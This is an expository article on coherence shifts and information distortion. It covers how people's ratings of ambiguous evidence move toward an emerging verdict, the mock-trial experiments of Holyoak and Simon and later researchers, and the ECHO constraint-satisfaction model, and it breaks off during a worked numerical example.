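# Coherence shifts: how people reinterpret ambiguous evidence to fit an emerging verdict

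## What a coherence shift is and how it is detected

In a coherence shift, a person's ratings of separate items of evidence move toward agreement with the verdict the person is reaching or has reached. Evidence for that verdict comes to look stronger and evidence against it weaker, so the case seems more one-sided than it did at the start. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1990s in mock trials, consumer choices, medical diagnosis and other settings where people have to reach a single answer from mixed evidence.

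A juror in a burglary trial hears a witness testify that the defendant left his sister's flat at about ten that evening and seemed to be in a hurry. The juror makes little of it, since people hurry for many reasons. Later a neighbor identifies the defendant as the man she saw near the burgled house, and the juror starts to think he did it. She has learned nothing more about why he was hurrying, but when she goes back over the testimony, the hurry looks to her like a sign that he was on his way to the burglary. Another juror, who heard the same testimony, distrusted the neighbor and leans toward acquittal. To him the hurry suggests that the defendant was afraid of missing the last bus.

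The hurry is ambiguous evidence because it fits both accounts of the evening fairly well, and honest people can disagree about how much it counts. Such evidence leaves the most room for a shift. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, a review that tries to explain many known biases with a single account, Simon and Read (2023) hold that weak or ambivalent beliefs give way to the pressure toward coherence, while firm and unequivocal ones resist it. They also think this pressure has limits, because people tend to avoid conclusions that blatantly violate their other beliefs.

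In bidirectional reasoning, the evidence shapes a person's conclusion, and the emerging conclusion also changes how the person judges the evidence. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, contrasted this with the usual picture of reasoning, in which a person works only from premises to a conclusion. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, applied the idea to trials, where judgments of both the facts and the legal premises can shift in this way.

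Reasoning in both directions is often harmless and sometimes indispensable. Simon and Read give the example of three smudged letters on a page. The first and last could each be a B or a D, and the middle one could be an E or an F. Of the eight possible strings, only "bed" is an English noun. The reader uses the letters to find the word and then uses the word to identify the letters, and nobody would call the result a mistake. The juror does something similar with the hurry, but she uses a verdict to interpret it when it should be helping her reach that verdict.

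Two more terms come from research on decisions that unfold over time. The leader is the option or verdict a person favors before making the final decision. Information distortion occurs when someone with a leader rates a new item as more favorable to that leader than people with no leaning do. The juror in the story re-rated an old item, because she already knew about the hurry when she heard the neighbor's identification. She would have distorted a new item if she had learned about the hurry only after the identification and immediately taken it as a sign of guilt.

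### When a shift counts as an error

People sometimes have good reasons to change their minds about evidence, so we need a standard for judging whether a shift is an error. Simon and Read use two informal norms. Directionality requires reasoning to go from premises to conclusions and never back. Invariance requires the elements of a problem to keep their values unless something logically relevant bears on them. Both norms apply to the juror's case, but neither is quantitative.

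Probability theory does, through Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. In its odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The odds on guilt are the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence. The prior odds are the odds before a new item of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the item is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent.

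Suppose a juror starts at even odds of guilt, a probability of 50%. She then hears evidence that is three times as probable if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent, a ratio of 3. Her odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. A second piece of evidence with a ratio of one third would bring her back to 50%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way, so it should not change her estimate, whether that is 50%, 75% or 99%.

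The leaning should enter this calculation only once, as the prior odds, and should not affect the likelihood ratio. Russo (2018), in *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion*, states that the prior and the new item must contribute independently to the revised probability. A person who distorts an item counts the prior twice, because it also influences how they read the item.

In an invented example, one juror thinks there is a 75% chance the defendant is guilty, and another thinks there is a 25% chance. Both hear a piece of evidence that favors neither side, so its true likelihood ratio is 1. The first juror reads it as mildly incriminating and gives it a ratio of 1.5, which raises her odds of guilt from 3 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The second reads it as equally exculpatory, with a ratio of two thirds, and drops to about 18%. They began 50 percentage points apart and are now about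 64 apart.

Russo suggests that this problem has attracted little notice partly because teachers usually explain Bayes' rule with colored balls drawn from an urn. People can't reinterpret a draw of three blue balls and seven green ones, however strongly they believed in blue beforehand, but they have plenty of room to reinterpret a witness's account of a man hurrying.

The likelihood ratio must be used carefully as a standard because it depends on what else a person knows. If the jury learned that the last bus left at midnight, the innocent explanation for hurrying at ten would be much weaker, and the ratio should rise. That revision would come from a relevant fact, whereas the juror in the example revised because of which way she was leaning. (Whether fitting an item to a favored hypothesis can itself be rational is disputed.) Experimenters therefore try to write items that have as little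 bearing on one another as possible. If the ratings of these items then start to move together, the most likely explanation is that the emerging verdict is influencing them.

### Rating the same arguments twice

One way to detect a coherence shift is to have people rate arguments in isolation, then rate them again after reaching a verdict in a case that includes those arguments. Holyoak and Simon designed this method for the first legal experiments on coherence shifts, in which college students played judges.

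Before participants knew of any case, they answered what looked like separate questions about business, law and public policy. One asked how far the Internet resembles a newspaper, and another asked how far it resembles a telephone system. After an unrelated task, participants read about a libel suit over a message an investor had posted online. The plaintiff likened the Internet to a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, and the defendant likened it to a telephone system, which is immune. Participants gave a verdict and then rated both analogies again, in nearly the same words, as arguments in the case. All ratings ran from −5 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The experimenters changed the order of the questions between rounds.

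Raw changes in these ratings cannot simply go into an average. A higher rating for the newspaper analogy helps the plaintiff, while a higher rating for the telephone analogy hurts him. So the researcher first turns every rating into a score for agreement with the plaintiff, reversing the sign of any rating that favors the defendant. The shift is then the change in that score, signed toward the verdict:

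*coherence shift = (score after the verdict − score in isolation) × (+1 for a plaintiff's verdict, −1 for a defendant's verdict)*

Suppose a participant at first mildly agrees with both analogies and rates each 1. If positive scores favor the plaintiff, her ratings become 1 for the newspaper and −1 for the telephone, an average of 0. She then finds for the plaintiff and now rates the newspaper analogy 3 and the telephone analogy −2. Her scores become 3 and 2, an average of 2.5, so she has shifted 2.5 points toward her verdict. A participant whose average fell by 2.5 points and who found for the defendant would also have a shift of 2.5.

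Counting a change in ratings as positive when it moves toward a person's verdict, and negative when it moves away, addresses another possible explanation. An argument may sound better inside a case because it has names and details attached. But that would tend to push everyone's ratings in the same direction, whereas in a coherence shift, ratings diverge between people who read the same material and reached opposite verdicts.

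Average ratings would move toward the verdict even if each participant found a different argument decisive and changed only that rating. Holyoak and Simon therefore also looked at correlations among the disputed points. A person's view of whether the investor acted out of spite has no obvious connection with her view of whether the Internet is like a newspaper, so the two ratings should be more or less unrelated when the points are judged in isolation. If people adjust all their views to fit a verdict, the correlations among all the points should rise.

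A harder problem is that ordinary one-way reasoning, from evidence to verdict, would also produce a positive score. A participant might see real merit in the newspaper analogy once she reads it in context, and find for the plaintiff for that reason. The general shift in ratings across unrelated points makes this explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out. A stronger test is to change a single item and see whether people's ratings of the others follow. Simon and Read explain that one changed item can sway the conclusion, which can then shift the ratings of items that have no logical connection to the changed one.

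### Rating new items one at a time

Much evidence arrives piece by piece. DeKay (2015), in *Predecisional Information Distortion*, a short review of the field, gives the example of a physician who forms an opinion while seeing the patient come in, hearing the complaint, asking questions, doing an examination, and perhaps ordering tests. DeKay credits J. Edward Russo and colleagues with an experimental design that follows this sequence. Participants read one item, rate which option it favors, and then report which option they favor given everything so far, before moving on to the next item. The second judgment identifies the leader, the option that is currently ahead.

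A second group supplies the baseline by rating the same items without having formed a leaning. For each item rated by someone with a leader,

*information distortion = (own rating − mean rating of people with no leaning) × (+1 if high ratings favor the leader, −1 if low ratings do)*

Suppose the scale runs from 1 (strongly favors option A) to 9 (strongly favors option B) and allows marks between whole numbers. People with no leaning give an item a mean rating of 5, so it is neutral. If a participant who currently prefers B rates it 6.2, her distortion is 6.2 − 5 = 1.2 points toward the option she prefers. A participant who prefers A and rates the item 3.8 also scores +1.2. If he had rated it 6.2 instead, his score would be −1.2, because he would have read the item against his own favorite.

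The leader in this formula is the option the participant favored just before she saw the item. If researchers instead used the preference she reported afterwards, an item that changed her mind on its merits would look like one she had reinterpreted to fit her preference.

The measure depends on a baseline from people who have not formed a preference, but people form preferences easily, even when nobody asks them to. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, took several steps to prevent this in their comparison group. The physicians in that group saw the items from three patient cases shuffled together, with each item attributed to a new patient identified only by a letter. The researchers varied the patients' ages by up to four years so that nobody would link two items to the same person, and they mixed in decoys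 about unrelated diseases. They never asked this group which diagnosis was more likely.

Even a careful baseline is an average, and physicians with no leaning may differ widely over what a symptom means, so one person's rating of 1.2 could be her sincere opinion of the item. Differences from the baseline become evidence of distortion when they favor the leading diagnosis across many people and items, especially if the researcher randomly assigns each person's initial leaning. Nurek and colleagues did this by opening each case with three items that strongly supported a randomly chosen diagnosis. They also ran a version in which each physician served as his or her own baseline by rating the items under the shuffled conditions too, with the two sessions a month apart.

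A single scale with A at one end and B at the other also can't show whether a rating that favors the leader too much comes from overstating the item's support for the leader or understating its support for the rival. Nurek and colleagues separated these by asking how much each item supported each diagnosis. Suppose the baseline group gives a symptom 6 points of support for diabetes and 6 for depression, and a physician who leans toward diabetes gives it 6.5 and 5. She has overstated the support for the leader by half a point (researchers call this proleader distortion) and understated the support for the rival by a full point (antitrailer distortion).

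No fixed formula converts a distortion of 1.2 scale points into a likelihood ratio or a number of percentage points on a verdict, which is a good reason to use neutral items. When people with no leaning place an item at the midpoint, its likelihood ratio is probably close to 1, so a systematic tilt toward whichever option is ahead is hard to justify under any conversion. Asking people for their preference after every item may also push them into having one. Researchers can test for this by omitting the questions for some participants and comparing the final choices.

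DeKay treats the two designs as complementary measures of a single tendency. They detect it at different moments. When people rate the same arguments twice, comparing their later ratings with their earlier ones can reveal a change in how they see familiar material. The step-by-step design detects the tendency when people first interpret new information, usually by comparing them with other people.

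### Selective search and after-the-fact justification

Coherence shifts are easy to confuse with selective search, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. A detective who settles on a suspect and stops interviewing other people is searching selectively. The two jurors in the burglary trial could not do this, because they heard the same testimony. Researchers using either design likewise give every participant the same items, so that differences in ratings cannot come from differences in what people read. Outside the laboratory, selective search and coherence shifts can reinforce each other. Simon and Read acknowledge that an emerging conclusion can influence what a person looks for or remembers, but they leave this out of their account.

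The other related phenomenon is justification after the fact, in which a person decides, perhaps for reasons she could not name, and then plays up the arguments for her choice. The best-known theory of this kind concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. It holds that people reduce this discomfort by changing one of the thoughts, classically after a decision. If coherence shifts occurred only after a decision, they could explain how people defend verdicts but not how they reach them. Simon and Holyoak (2020), in *Ex ante coherence shifts*, argue that the distortion comes earlier and helps produce the choice by making one course of action look better than its rivals.

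The two accounts differ on when the ratings change. Collecting ratings only before and after the verdict cannot show which account is right, because the change could have come at any point in between. Holyoak and Simon therefore had some participants rate the arguments an extra time before the verdict. To discourage these participants from deciding early, the researchers told them that a judge in a related case was about to issue a highly relevant ruling and that they should wait for it. In the meantime, the participants stated a preliminary leaning and rated the arguments. In the step-by-step design, participants always give these ratings before their final choice. Neither design can rule out that a participant privately decided before giving the ratings.

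## Legal-case experiments on reasoning in both directions

Holyoak and Simon wrote their libel case, *Quest v. Smith*, so that sensible people could decide it either way. Quest is a software company with mounting losses, ageing products and quarrelsome managers. Jack Smith, a shareholder, is angry that the top executive denies any trouble. He posts a message on an electronic bulletin board for investors, calling the company a sham and its situation hopeless. Days later the share price falls 35%, creditors demand their money, and two weeks after that Quest files for bankruptcy. After the filing, it emerges that Quest had been secretly developing a promising line of software and was a month from launching it. Quest sues Smith, claiming that his message destroyed the company.

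The parties disagree on six points, the first three about facts and the rest about law or policy:

| Point of dispute | Quest's position | Smith's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | The message was unfounded | It was well-founded |
| Cause | The message brought the company down | Mismanagement did |
| Motive | Smith was vindictive | He wanted to protect other investors |
| Regulation | He broke a company rule about warning management first | He complied with the rule |
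| Free speech | The law should regulate speech on the Internet | Society benefits from free speech there |
| Analogy | The Internet is like a newspaper | It is like a telephone system |

The participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played a federal appeals judge and had to find for one party. They could reread the facts and arguments while deciding, so their verdicts did not depend on how well they remembered the case.

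### An even split and confident judges

Fifty-four students took part in Experiment 1, and Holyoak and Simon based their main analysis on 48 of them. Of these, 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith, so the case was as ambiguous as the researchers had hoped. Most students were still confident that they had reached the best verdict. On a five-point scale, 75% gave one of the two highest ratings and only 5% gave one of the two lowest.

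Their views of the arguments had changed. Before hearing of the case, the students who would later find for Quest averaged 0.37 for agreement with Quest's side, and those who would find for Smith averaged −0.20. Afterwards the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. The gap between the groups grew from about 0.6 to about 3, so the average student moved about 1.2 toward his or her own verdict. Scores on all six points moved that way. The students' opinions were still fairly mild, averaging about 1.5 on a scale that runs to 5, although most of them were highly confident in their verdicts.

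The change was largest for the two analogies. Beforehand, both groups mildly agreed with each. Students who thought the Internet resembled a newspaper were, if anything, slightly more likely to think it resembled a telephone system (a correlation of 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1). Afterwards the correlation was −0.65. The students had come to treat the analogies as competing and preferred the one that supported their verdict.

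Holyoak and Simon also calculated how each point correlated with every other point and with the verdict, which makes 21 correlations. Before the case, 2 of the 21 were significantly positive, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce correlations that large. Afterwards 20 were, and the exception was the correlation between Smith's motive and free speech.

Six of the 21 correlations involve the verdict. Almost any theory predicts that these will be positive after the case, since people decide based on what they believe. The other 15, between largely unrelated points, are better evidence of a coherence shift. After the verdict, 14 of these 15 correlations were significant, compared with one before the case.

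### When the ratings moved

Thirty of the 54 students gave an extra set of ratings before the verdict, while they waited for another judge to rule in the related case. Holyoak and Simon gave them a strong reason to wait by telling them that the other judge had an outstanding reputation and that contradicting such a colleague would be embarrassing. Once these students had stated a preliminary leaning and rated the arguments, they learned that the other judge had fallen ill and that they would have to decide on their own.

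The two groups had already moved apart by the time of these interim ratings, and their scores did not change reliably afterwards. Most of the rise in the correlations had also happened by then. But confidence kept growing, from an average of 3.36 out of 5 for the preliminary leaning to 3.91 for the verdict, although the students received no new evidence in between.

These results count against justification after the fact, provided that the students had not already made up their minds when they said which way they were leaning. Six of the 30 later gave the opposite verdict, so at least some were probably still undecided.

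Three of these six switched from Smith to Quest, and their ratings of the arguments tended to switch too. The other three switched from Quest to Smith, but their ratings did not follow. When they found for Smith, their ratings still favored Quest by an average of about 2 points. Three people are far too few to support a theory, but their answers suggest that a person can reach a verdict without changing their view of the evidence to fit it.

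Holyoak and Simon left all six participants out of the main analysis after noticing that their answers looked different. Dropping participants for that reason tends to make a pattern look neater than it is. The exclusion probably didn't matter much here, because the 24 students who gave no interim ratings shifted about as much, and the researchers dropped none of them.

### Misremembered opinions

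In Experiment 2, Holyoak and Simon tested whether people could remember their original views after those views had shifted. Nineteen students rated the arguments, decided a slightly shortened version of the case a week later, and tried to recall their original ratings a week after that. Holyoak and Simon told them to give the old ratings even if they had since changed their minds. The students who had found for Smith remembered an average of −1.32, but their actual average had been −0.30. Those who had found for Quest remembered theirs almost exactly. With so few students, the difference between the two groups' memories could have been due to chance.

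Experiment 3 provided stronger evidence, with 63 students and a delay of only about half an hour. This time both groups misremembered their original ratings in the direction of their verdicts. Quest's supporters had given an average rating of −0.10 but recalled 0.16, and Smith's supporters had given −0.34 but recalled −0.81. Students' ratings after the verdict predicted their recalled ratings slightly better than their original ratings did.

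Holyoak and Simon conclude that people tend to believe they have always, to some degree, held their present views. Some of this may be sensible guessing, since someone who has forgotten an earlier rating has little to base a guess on except her current view. Either way, a juror who asks herself whether her verdict has changed how she sees the evidence may get the wrong answer, because her memory of her earlier views has also shifted.

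### Changing one thing about the defendant

In Experiment 3, Holyoak and Simon tried to produce the shift themselves by changing only what students read about Smith's past, because comparing people who chose different verdicts cannot establish cause and effect. Thirty-two students read that Smith had a record of constructive criticism that had helped the shareholders of other companies. Another 32 read that he had a record of harming and libeling the companies he invested in.

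Students who read about the unscrupulous Smith were much more likely to think that he had acted out of malice this time. They were also more likely to find against him, with 78% deciding for Quest, compared with 28% of those who read about the constructive Smith.

The results on the other five points are more important, because Smith's past had less bearing on them or none. Before reading the case, the two groups had similar average scores on these points (−0.27 for the students who would read about the unscrupulous Smith and 0.01 for the others). Afterward, the averages were 0.93 and −0.71. Holyoak and Simon argue that reasoning of this kind can be "alogical", since a defendant's shady history is no reason to think that the Internet resembles a newspaper.

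The separate results for each point are less clear. The groups differed reliably on whether the message was true, on what had caused the collapse, and on whether Smith had broken the company's rule (which only 36 students had rated beforehand, because of a clerical error). They did not differ reliably on the analogies (p = 0.12) or on free speech (p = 0.28). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change in Smith's character had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Free speech and the analogies are the points furthest removed from Smith's character, so a shift on them would be the hardest to justify. In their discussion, Holyoak and Simon write that students who read about the unscrupulous Smith became more supportive of regulating the Internet and less supportive of free speech on it. The separate result for free speech is too weak to support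 that claim.

The experiment was also too small to show that these two points had not shifted. With 32 people in each group, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect in psychology. Holyoak and Simon could easily have missed a modest effect on the analogies.

The same students then decided a second case, about how large a bonus an Internet company called Infoscience owed its employees. One side compared Infoscience to the local newspaper and the other to the local telephone company. Holyoak and Simon varied which side used which comparison, so that a general bias for or against companies could not explain any carry-over. The parties also disagreed about whether the employees or a new computer system deserved credit for the company's profits.

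Students who preferred the newspaper analogy in the libel suit tended to prefer it again here (a correlation of 0.45). On the question of who got the credit for the profits, students who had read about the unscrupulous Smith leaned slightly more toward whichever side cited the newspaper, but this difference only just reached significance. Smith's character had no reliable effect on the verdicts in the second case, where 66% of the students who had read about the unscrupulous Smith and 50% of the others voted for the side citing the newspaper. The preference for an analogy clearly carried over from one case to the next, but it is much less certain that a change in one defendant's character can alter the outcome of an unrelated case.

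### From libel to murder

Parts of the Quest case involve policy questions that may have no correct answer, but the verdict in a murder trial depends on what actually happened. Read, Snow and Simon (2003), in *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, recruited 334 adults through advertisements on a website and had them judge Tim O'Reilly, an employee accused of killing a security guard at his company. As in the libel experiments, participants first encountered the pieces of evidence in unrelated stories. In one story, a woman identified the man who had left flowers on a colleague's desk. In the trial, a technician similarly identified O'Reilly as the person he had seen hurrying out of the bookkeeper's office.

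About 36% of the participants convicted O'Reilly. They came to see the evidence as more incriminating than they had in the separate stories, while those who acquitted him came to see it as less incriminating. Read and colleagues also asked about general beliefs, such as whether people usually correctly identify someone they have seen once or twice before. These beliefs also shifted toward the verdict, though by less, so participants who convicted O'Reilly ended up with more faith in eyewitnesses in general.

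In a companion study, 183 adults predicted whether a dating couple would stay together, signaling their prediction by deciding whether to spend $50 on a necklace as an engagement gift. Their readings of the facts shifted toward the prediction, but their general beliefs about relationships did not change. The researchers told some participants that the task measured their social intelligence, hoping to make them think harder, but this did not affect the size of the shift.

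Simon, Snow and Read (2003) extended their earlier work in five studies on a factually complex legal case, described in the working paper *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*. The study numbers differ in the version that appeared in a psychology journal in 2004. In Study 1, changing the strength of the evidence changed how many people chose each verdict but not the pattern of shifts. The pattern also stayed the same when the researchers changed the standard of proof, and it was similar among people with different attitudes.

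In Study 4, Simon, Snow and Read found that when people changed their minds about the verdict, their evaluations of the facts changed to match. This fits the idea that the conclusion influences how people see the evidence, but the reverse is just as possible. A person might first doubt a witness and then change sides for that reason.

In Study 5, the researchers addressed this problem by assigning participants a verdict. Participants imagined being a law student assigned to a retired judge who arbitrates labor disputes (described in Engel and Glöckner, 2014, *Role Induced Bias in Court*). The assigned verdict strongly affected how they evaluated the evidence. Since they had not chosen the verdict, their evaluations could not have caused it.

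An assigned verdict differs from one that emerges from a person's own thinking. People who are given a side may deliberately look for arguments in its favor, and some may simply play along. Engel and Glöckner's experiments make playing along a less likely explanation. Their participants acted as prosecutor or defense counsel and, after that role had ended, predicted how the court would rule. Their predictions remained biased even though they expected a substantial payment for accuracy. Studies with assigned sides therefore provide good evidence that a conclusion can change how people see the evidence for it, but much less information about how strongly a juror's own half-formed opinion does so.

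### A leaning that the first ratings missed

In most of these experiments people choose their own verdict, so the groups that researchers compare may have differed from the start. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen raised a similar problem with a long line of studies on how choosing affects preferences. In those studies people rate several things, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item usually rises and that of the rejected one falls, but Chen and Risen pointed out that this can happen even when nobody's preferences have changed.

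Suppose a woman gives two posters a 6 each. Her ratings are a little imprecise, and if she rated the posters many times, her ratings would average 6.5 and 5.5. Offered a choice, she will probably take the poster she prefers, and her next ratings will probably be closer to 6.5 and 5.5. The gap between her ratings has grown by about a point, but only because her choice revealed a preference that her first ratings had missed.

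The Quest experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because Holyoak and Simon did not select people or arguments whose initial ratings were close. If a stable leaning had guided both the ratings and the verdict, with only random error in the ratings, the two verdict groups should have been about as far apart before the case as after it. In Experiment 1, they were five times as far apart afterwards. In Experiment 2, Quest's and Smith's future supporters started with nearly identical average ratings (−0.34 and −0.30) and ended about 2 points apart.

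Students who would reach different verdicts did differ from the beginning on one question, whether the law should regulate communications on the Internet. In Experiment 1, those who would later find for Quest agreed that it should (an average of 1.96), while those who would find for Smith disagreed (−1.09). The difference appeared again in Experiment 3. Holyoak and Simon suggest that this opinion may have led some students toward their verdicts, and in their computer simulation of the case, a slight initial opposition to regulation was enough to tip the decision toward Smith. This plausibly explains why people chose the side they did, but not why someone who dislikes regulation should come to believe that mismanagement ruined Quest.

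Several of the early questions were about companies and their critics, so they should have revealed a broader attitude such as sympathy for companies over their critics. If such sympathies had guided the students' answers, the answers should already have been correlated, but mostly they were not.

Experiment 3 best answers this objection. Holyoak and Simon decided which version of Smith each student read about, and the groups' scores on the other points differed even when the students were compared only by the version they had read. A hidden preference cannot explain that difference, because the students did not choose their version. The objection also does not apply to Simon, Snow and Read's Study 5, where the researchers assigned the verdicts.

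### Questions that change their meaning inside a case

People may also change their answers because the second question is not quite the same as the first. In the early question about truth, students judged whether an observer was right to call an unnamed, declining company's situation hopeless. The later question was about Quest, which the students now knew had been a month away from launching a promising product. Anyone might reasonably change their rating after learning that. It is also reasonable to treat two analogies as rivals once a court has to choose between them.

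Such changes also would not always move everyone's ratings in the same direction. One student might be impressed by the new software and another by the falling sales, and each might then decide accordingly.

The logic of the dispute explains some of the results better than others. Holyoak and Simon separated pairs of statements that opposed each other on the same point, like the two analogies, from pairs that merely supported different sides, like the telephone analogy and the proposal to regulate the Internet. Before the case, both kinds of pairs were close to uncorrelated. Afterwards, the average correlation was −0.46 for direct opponents and −0.24 for the rest. The logic of the dispute can explain why direct opponents became negatively correlated. It is harder to see why people who favored regulation would also tend to agree less with the telephone analogy, unless they were adjusting both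 views to fit the same verdict.

The general beliefs in the O'Reilly case are also useful here, because the questions about them hardly changed between the two rounds. These beliefs moved with the verdict, even though O'Reilly's guilt has almost no bearing on how accurate eyewitnesses usually are. The same did not happen in the study of the dating couple, so this result should not be given too much weight.

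Experiment 3 again allows a cleaner comparison, because both groups went from the isolated questions to the same lawsuit and differed only in what they read about Smith's past. The new setting therefore can't explain the gap between the groups, but the information about his past might.

### Reasonable distrust of a man with a bad record

Someone who has libeled companies before may well have done it again, and a judge has good reason to be cautious about his account. If the students trusted the unscrupulous Smith less, they would also have been less inclined to believe that his message was accurate, that mismanagement caused the collapse, and that he had followed the rules. Smith's past would then have affected their views on these points directly, rather than through the verdict. This objection is serious because these are the same three points on which Experiment 3 found reliable differences.

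Holyoak and Simon tested it with structural equation modeling. In this technique, a researcher proposes which factors affect which, works out the correlations those effects would produce, and measures how far the data depart from them. In the coherence model, Smith's past directly affects only the judgment of his motive. That judgment affects the verdict, which in turn affects all the other points. The researchers compared this with three credibility models, in which Smith's past also directly affects other points. One limited these direct effects to the factual points and the rule, and the other two extended them to free speech and the analogies.

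All three credibility models fitted the data poorly. On an index from 0 to 1, where values above 0.90 usually indicate a good fit, the best of them scored 0.85 and the final coherence model scored 0.98. This comparison somewhat favours the coherence model, because Holyoak and Simon had improved it after looking at the data by adding a link between truth and cause. The original version scored 0.90 and failed a standard test, as did the credibility models. Still, it fitted better than any credibility model and needed fewer adjustable parameters.

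The comparison weakens the credibility explanation but does not rule it out. The models had eleven variables and were based on only 64 students. Holyoak and Simon did not have enough data to estimate influences in both directions at once. They also did not report a mixed model, in which a bad record directly reduces trust in Smith and the verdict then changes the ratings further, though this is perhaps the most natural guess about what happened.

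Ratings of free speech and the analogies would make a better test, because Smith's honesty is irrelevant to whether the Internet is like a newspaper. In the coherence model, his past had a significant indirect effect on both, but that calculation assumes that the verdict influences the ratings, which is the point in dispute. The direct comparisons between the groups were inconclusive.

Another way around the problem is to change something irrelevant to the evidence. In *The Coherence Effect*, Simon, Stenstrom and Read (2015) changed which outcome of a case participants were motivated to favor in one study, and participants' emotions toward one of the people involved in another. In both studies the effects spread to other judgments about the case. Wanting someone to win is no reason to think the evidence for their side is better, so these results are harder to explain as sensible judgments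 of credibility.

### Replications

Experiment 2 is the closest thing to a direct replication of the first Quest experiment, but it used a shortened case, a longer delay and only 19 students. The basic shift appeared again in Experiments 2 and 3, which the original researchers reported in the same paper. No independent team appears to have published a direct replication with the same case and questions.

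Many other experiments have tested the same idea with different materials. Simon and colleagues list studies of legal decisions (including one from 2001 by Simon, Pham, Le and Holyoak), factual inquiries, choices between job offers, probability judgments and financial auditing. Simon or Holyoak took part in several of these, but other researchers, including Andreas Glöckner, found the effect without them. The general tendency is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one lawsuit or laboratory. There is weaker evidence that a defendant's character affects judgments on unrelated legal questions, and the most useful test would be an independent repeat of Experiment 3 with a few hundred participants.

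## How a network of mutual constraints produces the shift

The legal experiments show that ratings of separate arguments move together toward a verdict, but not how this happens. The most developed explanation is constraint satisfaction, a process in which linked propositions raise or lower one another's acceptance until the whole set is stable. The idea came from research on reading. In 1981 the psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a computer model of word recognition in which letters and the words containing them support each other, which is how a reader can recognize "bed" even when all three letters are smudged. Models of verdicts use much the same arithmetic, with arguments in place of letters.

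Social psychologists had wanted such a mechanism for decades. In *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, Simon and Holyoak (2002) recall that in 1968 Milton Rosenberg pictured a person's attitudes as metal disks on a floor, with green strings joining those that support each other and red strings joining those that conflict. Lifting one disk pulls up others. Rosenberg could offer this only as a metaphor. Theories at the time mostly dealt with two or three ideas at once and had no reliable way to work out how a larger set would settle.

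### Units, links and outside support

Holyoak and Simon's model is a variant of ECHO, a program that the philosopher Paul Thagard wrote to compare rival explanations, including scientific theories. As Thagard (1997) describes it in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, each proposition is a unit whose activation ranges from −1 (full rejection) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (full acceptance). These activations are not probabilities.

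A link has a positive weight if it joins two propositions that support each other, such as a hypothesis and the evidence it explains, and a negative weight if the propositions compete, even if both could be true. A meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have helped kill off the dinosaurs, but scientists usually treat them as rival explanations, so ECHO puts a negative link between them.

Every link has the same weight in both directions, so if an argument supports a verdict, the verdict supports the argument just as strongly. This is how the model produces bidirectional reasoning. Conditional probabilities are not symmetrical in this way. Rain makes a wet lawn almost certain, but Holyoak and Simon point out that in southern California a wet lawn is more likely to be the result of sprinklers. They accept that people often reason in one direction about such things, but deny that people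 always do.

The network also needs support from outside, because coherence alone cannot determine which beliefs a person should accept. *Coherence*, a textbook chapter by Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), shows why with a simple scoring rule. A positive link between two propositions is satisfied when a person accepts both or rejects both, and a negative link is satisfied when the person accepts one and rejects the other. The coherence of a set of beliefs is the total weight of its satisfied links. If the person instead accepted everything they had rejected and rejected everything they had accepted, the total would stay the same.

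ECHO breaks the tie with a special unit whose activation is always 1. This unit has positive links to propositions that report observations, so they start with some acceptability of their own, though the rest of the network can still outweigh this support. In Holyoak and Simon's simulation, the special unit represents prior knowledge and can slightly raise or lower the activation of any argument.

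### The update rule

ECHO calculates the activations in repeated cycles. In each cycle it first adds up the influences on every unit:

*net_j = Σ_i w_ij × a_i(t)*

Here *a_i(t)* is the activation of unit *i* at cycle *t*, and *w_ij* is the weight of the link between units *i* and *j*. The sum covers every unit linked to *j*, including the outside unit. An accepted supporter raises the net input to *j*, and an accepted rival lowers it. A rejected rival also raises the net input, because a negative weight times a negative activation is positive.

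The program then updates all the units at once:

*a_j(t+1) = a_j(t) × (1 − θ) + net_j × (max − a_j(t)), if net_j is above 0*

*a_j(t+1) = a_j(t) × (1 − θ) + net_j × (a_j(t) − min), otherwise*

The decay rate, *θ*, is the share of its activation that a unit loses each cycle. The limits *max* and *min* are 1 and −1. The terms in the last brackets measure how much room a unit has left to move, so a unit near its limit changes less in response to the same input.

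This process may not settle, because activation can circulate through the links and make the units swing back and forth. For most of his main examples, Thagard ran the program 1,000 times with different settings. It worked well as long as the supporting links were weak relative to the inhibiting ones. He chose standard values of 0.04 for support, −0.06 for inhibition and 0.05 for decay. Larger networks did not need more cycles to settle.

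### Two arguments and two verdicts

In an invented case, argument A supports guilt and argument B supports innocence, each through a link of 0.10. The arguments inhibit each other through a link of −0.10, and the verdicts inhibit each other through a link of −0.20, since a jury can't return both. Decay is 0.05. The juror initially finds A slightly more convincing, so A gets 0.02 of outside support and B gets 0.01. The figures that follow come from applying Thagard's rule to these numbers.

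If the arguments were linked only to the outside unit, each would settle where its outside support balanced its decay, with A at 0.29 and B at 0.17. These values are like the ratings of someone who considers each argument in isolation and mildly agrees with both.

With all the links in place, every unit starts at 0. After one cycle, A is at 0.02 and B at 0.01. In the second cycle, A gets 0.02 from outside but loses 0.001 because of B, for a net input of 0.019. Its new activation is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.019 × 0.98, or about 0.038. B gets 0.01 from outside and loses 0.002 because of A, so it reaches only 0.017. The verdict units have also started to rise, guilt to 0.002 and innocence to 0.001.

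| Cycle | Argument A | Argument B | Guilt | Innocence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
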